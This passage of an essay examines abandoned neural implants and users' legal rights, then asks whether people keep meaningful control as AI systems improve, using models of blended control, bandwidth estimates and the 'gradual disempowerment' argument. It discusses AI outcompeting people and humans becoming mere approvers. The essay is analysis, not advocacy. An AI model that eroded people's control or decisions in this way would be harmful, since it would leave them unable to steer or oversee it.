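- Ross Doerr needed information. He developed severe vertigo, and his doctor wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour. The scanner's magnets can interact with the implant, so the clinic had to consult Second Sight first, but nobody answered. He had a CT scan instead, which found nothing but left him unsure.
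- Terry Byland, the only person with an implant in each eye, may one day need a repair to the implants themselves. Both still worked when he spoke to *IEEE Spectrum*, but he knew that nobody could fix them.

Even a company that is still in business can't always repair its device. Barbara Campbell's eye implant failed in a New York subway station in 2013, after four years of use, and its maker, Second Sight, tried to fix it but couldn't. She left it in because she did not think removing it was worth the risk of another operation.

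After *IEEE Spectrum* contacted Second Sight, the company offered doctors remote advice and users a limited stock of glasses and belt units, but no repairs or replacements for the implants. In August 2022, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, whose shareholders received 77 percent of the combined company. MedTech Dive reports that the business then focused on implants for weight loss, and that Cortigent, the subsidiary that took over the vision implants, later had only seven employees.

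The head of the merged company had already ruled out selling the Argus again. After the third year of the Orion study, three of the six participants had the device removed and the other three kept using it. Neurotech Reports describes a plan for Cortigent to merge with ClearOne and run a larger Orion trial with about 60 patients. Cortigent would first have to manufacture and validate new Orion systems, and the plan would not give Byland a way to have an Argus repaired.

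### The patient who offered to buy her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received NeuroVista's experimental seizure-warning implant in 2010. Like some other participants in the trial, she came to see the device as part of herself. In 2013, NeuroVista ran out of money and participants were told to have their implants removed. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Leggett and her husband tried to negotiate with the company and offered to remortgage their house. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) states that NeuroVista refused to sell, partly because of the device's proprietary parts. Leggett was the last person in the trial to have the implant removed.

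There was a medical case for removing the device, because the company would no longer be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected. Leggett appears to have consented to the operation, but her alternative was to keep a device in her head that nobody would maintain.

Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook argued in 2023 that cases like hers raise a human-rights issue, because if a device has become part of who someone is, removing it against her wishes is more like attacking her than taking back equipment. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, quoted in the same magazine, also holds that no patient should be forced to have a device removed.

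Saver and Saver point out that US law already treats some objects as extensions of the body, so the argument does not depend on the philosophical claim that a tool can be part of the mind. For example, striking a cane out of someone's hand can count as battery even if the attacker never touches the person. An implant is connected to its user far more closely than a cane is.

A right to refuse removal would have let Leggett keep the device, but she also needed batteries, technical support and a doctor who understood the system. Someone would have needed both the money and a duty to provide these, and NeuroVista had no money left. Her case supports setting aside money for support in advance at least as strongly as it supports a right against forced removal.

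### Users who kept their implants going

Autonomic Technologies made an implant for cluster headaches, which are rare but extremely painful. Drew's feature for *Nature* describes one user, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, who had suffered as many as eight hour-long attacks a day before he heard of the device. The company halted its trials in 2019. Saver and Saver report that more than 700 people wanted to go on using the implant, but the company would not let them adjust the protected software needed to recalibrate it.

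Hackaday's *What Happens When Implants Become Abandonware* (2022) describes users trying to extend the device's life themselves or returning to drugs that worked less well. Maintaining the device themselves gave users some control, but it required technical skill that most patients do not have.

Access to the software returned after another company bought the intellectual property and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the implant a designation meant to speed up promising devices. So at least part of the users' problem had been a lack of permission, which someone could restore without surgery, though restoring it would not repair a broken electrode in Byland's eye.

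### When the missing part is a language model

A speech implant or a planning assistant may rely on a language model that runs on another company's servers. That company could replace the model overnight without touching the user's equipment. Willett and colleagues found that a different language model can produce different text from the same brain recordings. The new model might be better on average but still introduce errors for a particular user, such as changing a friend's name from "Dov" to "Dave".

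In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a companion or a way of working that they relied on. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The protests are evidence of attachment and disruption, but they don't measure how much harm the removal did. Someone whose only fast means of speaking depends on a model could lose much more than these users, most of whom could still speak and write without GPT-4o.

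Losing a model differs from losing an implant because every user loses it at once, and nobody can lend a spare, as a fellow user did for Perk. But replacing a model requires no surgery. If a user could take her vocabulary, notes and corrections to another provider, she could keep much of what she had. Access to her data can therefore protect her continued use of a system as well as her privacy.

### What the law requires in 2026

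US courts have so far not recognised a right to keep using an experimental treatment, as Foulkes and colleagues explain. In 1979, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by terminally ill cancer patients to an unapproved drug. In 2007, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution gives such patients no right to experimental drugs.

The closest precedents for implants are lawsuits against the drug company Amgen, which stopped its trials of a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Some participants believed the treatment was helping them and pointed out that the consent form mentioned continuing for another 24 months. The courts ruled against them because Amgen had not signed the form and had made no direct promise. Saver and Saver think the same reasoning would probably apply to implants.

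Regulations also give users little help. Researchers must tell participants how long a trial should last, but the federal rules say very little about what anyone owes them afterwards. An ethics board can threaten to withdraw its approval while a study is running, but not once it has ended. When the FDA decides whether to approve a device, nothing clearly requires it to consider what happens if the maker stops supporting the device.

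Patients therefore depend heavily on what each company promises, and the known promises are limited. In the BROADEN trial of brain stimulation for depression, the sponsor agreed to pay for either removal or a rechargeable battery, but not for maintenance or further operations. The trial stopped after the implant failed to show a significant benefit over the control group. Still, 44 participants who felt it had helped them asked to keep it, and some of them could not afford the upkeep.

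The consent form for another depression trial required participants or their insurers to pay for every operation to replace a battery. It is hard to tell how typical these terms are, because fewer than a fifth of published studies of deep brain stimulation described what happened to participants when the study ended. Telling patients in advance may not be enough, since in one study about a third of participants could not recall any discussion of access after the trial, even within weeks of consenting.

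Among the main ethical codes, the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association revised in 2024, comes close to protecting continued use. It requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial begins, continued access for participants who still need a treatment that proves beneficial and reasonably safe. But it doesn't specify who must pay or for how long. It is also unclear whether the 44 people in BROADEN would qualify, because they felt a benefit that the trial as a whole did not find.

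Since January 2025, European Union rules have required a manufacturer that expects to stop supplying a device to give notice, normally six months ahead, if the interruption could cause serious harm. Second Sight's users would have welcomed such notice, but the rules do not require a manufacturer to keep supplying the device.

Most of the new law on neurotechnology concerns data instead:

- In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain activity, to delete the data it held on a former senator, Guido Girardi. With his free licence, he had been unable to export his own recordings. The judgment protected his privacy, not his use of the headset.
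- California, Colorado and Montana have passed laws that protect neural data. They fill a gap in the federal health privacy law, which mainly covers doctors, hospitals and insurers and may not reach data that an implant sends to its manufacturer.
- A bill that US senators introduced in 2025, the MIND Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how companies should handle neural data.
- UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It sets standards for governments but is not a binding treaty, so it gives a patient no direct claim against a manufacturer.

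A patient could win every right in the three American and Chilean examples and still have an implant that nobody will repair.

### What would keep a device working?

Each proposed remedy addresses a different kind of failure:

| Remedy | Whom it could help | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow: a third party holds the software and manuals and releases them if the maker closes | Doerr's doctors, and users of the headache implant | Provide experts who can use them |
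| A bond, insurance or a separate fund | Leggett, with batteries and medical care | Buy parts that nobody makes |
| Open standards for batteries and other components | Perk, when his belt unit broke | Repair electrodes inside the body |
| A right to repair | Users with the skill to maintain their own devices | Make every repair safe |
| A language model on the user's own computer | Someone whose provider retires a model | Keep the model secure and up to date |

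Saver and Saver propose that ethics boards require a bond, insurance or a separate account before a trial starts, unless the board waives the requirement in writing. Patients would then not have to sue a bankrupt company. Saver and Saver acknowledge that money alone may not secure continued care if the remaining hospitals lack the expertise, though it could still pay for other treatment.

Manufacturers object to the cost of such a reserve. If Second Sight had set aside 5 percent of its US price for each of 350 systems, it would have had about $2.6 million. That is enough for some 65 operations at $40,000 each, one estimate of the cost of replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator. No replacement for the Argus existed, but the money could have bought spare belt units and paid someone to answer hospitals' questions. Setting it aside would also have increased the company's losses on the product.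 If the required reserve is too large, some devices may never reach patients.

Their arguments about safety and liability are strong when they concern the treatment itself. During a trial, researchers monitor participants closely, and an independent board often reviews the data. Someone who keeps using the device after the trial has less protection, and the maker may be sued if the device injures her. A company may also have good reason to stop providing a treatment. In the Amgen litigation, the evidence included brain lesions in monkeys that had received the drug. Raising the current of a brain stimulator could injure an amateur in ways that replacing the battery in a belt unit would not.

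That argument is a much weaker reason to withhold information. Telling Doerr's clinic whether it could safely scan him would have reduced the danger. A manufacturer could keep control of the stimulation limits while it operates. It could still deposit its scanning instructions, specifications for external parts and calibration software with a third party, who would release them to qualified clinicians if the company closed.

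Foulkes and colleagues think brain implants need their own rules because the implants are invasive, last for years and make patients dependent on specialised support. Saver and Saver reply that patients can depend just as heavily on a drug, as the Amgen participants believed they did, and that stricter rules for implants alone could push investment elsewhere. They would apply the funding requirement to any technology that carries a risk of abandonment. This would avoid singling out implants, but a small company with one product would still face the cost.

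A company can also argue that participants accepted the terms. Some people would rather have an implant for three years than never have one, and banning trials without lifelong support would take that choice from them. The argument is strongest when what happened is a risk they accepted. A patient who agrees that a trial may end because the device doesn't work has not obviously agreed to lose a working device because investors withdrew. Saver and Saver note that US rules do not expressly require researchers to disclose such business reasons.

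With language models, a provider could reduce the harm at less medical risk by letting users keep an old version for a fixed period and test the new one alongside it. A man who speaks through such a system could sensibly start by testing whether the new model can still say "Dov". A local copy would protect users more because the provider could not withdraw it, but users would have to maintain it and would keep its mistakes until they updated it.

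## Does the person's share of control shrink as the AI improves?

Most updates make an AI system better at its job, even if it stops recognizing a friend's name for a few users. Some funders of brain-computer interfaces believe that if people link themselves closely enough to AI, they can stay in charge of it as it improves.

### The hope behind merging

While setting up the implant company Neuralink in 2017, Elon Musk tweeted that the aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other" (Shen, 2017). Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical uses as a step towards his goal of "long-term symbiosis" with AI, which he considers the best defence against AI leaving humans behind. CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020) takes its title from his description of the future he wants.

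Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2017 blog post. He warned that humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away (The Nation, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. The alternative was to merge, which he called "probably our best-case scenario" (The Debrief). He counted a close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, so it need not involve surgery. He has since co-founded Merge Labs to build devices that connect human brains to computers (Bloomberg, *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers*, 2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

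Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry per second. *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the unofficial site Muskwiki, quotes a 2024 podcast in which he said human output averages less than one bit per second over a day. If a slow connection excludes people from an AI's decisions, a faster one should let them take part.

A person could keep up with an AI without steering it. Business Insider quotes Musk as saying that with a high-bandwidth interface, "We can actually go along for the ride", a phrase that also describes a passenger. The opposing argument is that as the machine gets faster and better, the person's corrections increasingly slow it down or make the result worse, until she only approves what it would have done anyway.

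### Why a better machine gets more weight

The rule that divides a movement between user and machine can produce this outcome even if nobody intends it. Suppose a designer chooses α, the machine's weight in a blended command, so that a robotic hand lands as close as possible to a cup. If the user's errors and the machine's are independent and neither tends to one side, the best value is

α = u² / (u² + m²)

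where u is the typical size of the user's error and m is the typical size of the machine's.

| User's error | Machine's error | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 4 cm | 0.5 |
| 4 cm | 2 cm | 0.8 |
| 4 cm | 1 cm | 0.94 |
| 2 cm | 1 cm | 0.8 |
| 2 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.94 |

In the first three rows, the user steers equally well, but her weight falls from 50 to 6 percent because the machine improves. When her error is 4 cm and the machine's is 1 cm, the blend is off by about 0.97 cm, so a designer who removed her would lose almost no precision. In the fourth row, a better implant restores some of her weight, but in the last row the machine has improved just as much, and her weight is back at 6 percent. An implant therefore preserves her share only if it reduces her errors as fast as AI development reduces the machine's.

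### A few bits can carry the decision

The formula assumes that the machine is reaching for the cup she wants. If there are eight cups and the machine has no information about which one she wants, it will pick the right one an eighth of the time, however precise it is. She can specify the cup with 3 bits.

Moving an arm takes far more information than the 3 bits that pick the cup. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in this debate, calculates that describing a person's posture requires about 465 bits per second, or about 2,300 bits over a five-second reach. It assumes 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. Paradromics considers these assumptions modest because people can control many joints to within a degree, although the body's mechanics rule out many combinations.

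People without implants don't decide every detail of their movements either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a skilled Rubik's cube solver who makes only a few high-level decisions per second, such as which face to turn. The rest depends on practised movements, the spinal cord, touch and the mechanics of the cube. We don't usually say that the spinal cord has taken control. By the same reasoning, a person with an implant can let a machine carry out an entire reaching movement and still decide everything they care about.

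Unlike the spinal cord, an AI system can predict which cup she will want. Suppose it learns her habits and predicts correctly 95 percent of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the other seven cups, her selection now adds only about 0.43 bits of information to its prediction. She still fully controls which cup she gets, as long as the machine waits for her selection.

A designer who wants to save time has a reason to let the AI guess what the user wants instead of asking. In *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), a user needs four seconds to select one of ten targets, which is at most 0.83 bits per second. Suppose that asking the user also takes four seconds and that undoing a wrong guess takes 30. Guessing then saves time once the AI's error rate falls below about 13 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, undoing wrong guesses takes an average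 of 1.5 seconds per guess. Once the AI stops asking, the user has only a veto, which she needs when she wants something unusual.

The argument from a few bits also works best when somebody can list the options. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A 50-word instruction for such a task contains perhaps 250 bits, and it leaves open many choices that someone doing the work herself would make along the way. An AI system has to settle those choices from its prior or come back and ask.

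### Would a faster connection help?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, how hard someone strikes a key doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

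The fingers don't seem to limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled cube and then solves it without looking. One champion studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second before he began to solve it. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom they thank in their paper, agrees that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

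The figure is very approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognising objects. That spread hardly affects their main question of why behaviour is a hundred million times slower than the senses, but it matters more to a patient, who would notice if she could communicate four times as fast.

Others object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics makes much the same point with its posture calculation. This is a good reason to want more bandwidth in an implant that restores walking, but it does little to support Musk's argument, which is about communicating thoughts to an AI.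 Sauerbrei found the estimate for conscious tasks convincing. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans remains possible, though nobody has shown that it exists.

People who can't speak could still gain a lot from a better connection. At 1 bit per character, Casey's 56 words per minute through his speech implant is about 4.7 bits per second, compared with about 13 for comfortable narration in English. Someone who can already talk to an assistant has much less to gain. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on working with AI agents, estimates that a person can convey at most about 20 bits per second to an agent, the natural limit of speech, but that an agent could convey much more to a person because it can use diagrams. If so, a better connection may increase the AI's influence on the person more than the person's influence on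 the AI.

Adding electrodes to an implant also doesn't help a person make more decisions. Jiang distinguishes what an implant records, what a computer can decode from it, and what the person has selected and authorised as her own expression. A better implant might pick up six words that she considered and rejected along with the one she meant. She still has to choose, and if she doesn't, the extra speed comes from the machine guessing which word she meant.

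Musk's average of less than one bit per second mostly reflects how little of the day people spend communicating. Someone who typed at 10 bits per second for one hour and communicated nothing else would average 0.4 over 24 hours. Ten bits per second is already enough to pick one of eight targets three times a second. Working out which target is worth having takes longer. For example, Nadia took two weeks to decide whether to resign, a yes-or-no answer that carries at most one bit.

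An implant could still help people stop a machine. A stop command takes only one bit, so an implant that sent it a second sooner and without mistakes could give its user more control than one that sent a thousand times as much data.

### What people add to a team

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, and Kasparov credited their skill in managing the programs. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human. In correspondence chess, where players are allowed to use them, games between leading players now nearly always end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results what the players add.

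Chess is the worst case for the person because the machine is already set up to win. She can contribute only better moves, and as the machine improves, she eventually has none. If she wanted an exciting game instead of a win, she would still contribute the goal, because the machine could get it only from her.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems are old, but the finding suggests that people stop being useful in a task at about the point where the AI becomes better at it than they are.

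Puzzle experiments published by Shaw and Nave in 2026 suggest that the range of chatbot accuracy in which a person and a chatbot do better together than either does alone can be narrow. If people's success rates with right and wrong advice stayed the same however accurate the chatbot was, that range would be about 36 to 52 percent. Below it, the person would do better without the chatbot, and above it, the chatbot would do better without the person.

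Anthropic's 2026 test of dangerous commands supports the same conclusion, because the human testers caught almost nothing that the automated check missed. As in chess, the testers and the check served the same goal, and an outsider could tell which answers were right.

These results show that a person shouldn't expect to keep her role by being better at the work than the AI, but not that she is useless when the goal is her own. If the AI suggests a restaurant, for example, there is no answer key to settle whether it or the diner is right.

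### If everyone's share shrinks

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose influence in this way without any AI system seizing power. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI progressively outcompetes people in the economy and in culture, and as these parts of society rely less on people, people become less able to keep them in line with human values. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, has to take some account of what they want, and it would need to do so less if AI supplied most of both.

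Sharma and colleagues suggest that people could first face competition from teams of humans and AI. For example, a columnist who writes one article a week might have a rival who publishes one a day, which an AI drafts and he skims. If editors reward volume, most of what readers see will carry the model's slant, even though a person signed every article. Sharma and colleagues write that, at the extreme, people could become "substrates" through which AI lives. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so neither paper independently supports the other.

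The suggestion is conditional. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure whether the work of such teams expresses people's values less well, and severe potential for disempowerment was rare in the conversations they studied. The team might even express those values better. For example, someone too busy to comment on a plan to clear a forest may send a good comment with an AI's help. People can also lose skills without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

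An economist might add that the customers are human, so a business that ignores what people want will fail. This protects people better as buyers than as authors or workers, since the columnist's readers may be satisfied with her rival's articles. It also protects buyers less once they let an assistant choose for them. Voters can pass laws to limit all this, and probably would if the harm were obvious, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that voters' leverage may decline before the harm becomes obvious.

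The pressure described in this argument is real, but nobody knows how strong it is. Merging with machines wouldn't remove it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will need a closer fusion with machines to keep their "collective grasp on the world". Linked people might avoid being replaced, but they would still compete with each other, and where the AI is better at the work, those who interrupted it least would usually win. According to Bloomberg, entrepreneurs and investors already anticipate that people may feel compelled to augment their brains.

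### What it costs to keep a share

Designers can hold the person's share up, but each way of doing so gives up some performance.

In a goal query, the machine asks the user what she wants before it acts, without showing her its guess. In the example of the eight cups, asking every time takes 2.5 seconds longer per reach than guessing, or about four minutes a day for someone who makes 100 reaches. Asking on a random tenth of those reaches adds only 25 seconds a day. These random questions are worth having even when the machine is usually right. If it picks the wrong cup, she may drink from it anyway because correcting the mistake takes half a minute, and the machine would then count its guess as a success. Her answers to the random questions would show that her tastes had changed.

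Designers can set a default that requires some effort to go along with the machine. For example, a writing assistant might show no draft until the user has stated her main point. Stating it in ten words would take Casey about 11 seconds, which is a nuisance when he is ordering lunch but a small demand when he is writing to a friend about a quarrel. This step doesn't guarantee much, since the British writers who had already put their opinions into words still tended to prefer the AI's paragraph.

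Decisions reserved for the person stay with her however accurate the AI becomes. Suppose a person makes the choice she would later endorse 90 percent of the time, because she is often tired, and an assistant would do so 97 percent of the time. If she reserves ten decisions a month, she will make 0.7 more mistakes on average than the assistant would. That is a lot if she is only picking trains. She may not see it as a loss at all when deciding what to say at her father's funeral, because she wants the words to be hers even if the assistant's would be better. She should probably also reserve the decision about what to reserve, or the assistant could gradually shorten the list.

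The choice between these designs can depend on the stakes. When a mistake wastes an hour instead of 30 seconds, a four-second question is worth asking if the machine is wrong more than about once in 900 times. A person using an assistant at home can spare the four seconds, but a company whose agents ask thousands of times a day may lose business to rivals whose agents don't, unless a rule makes the rivals ask too.
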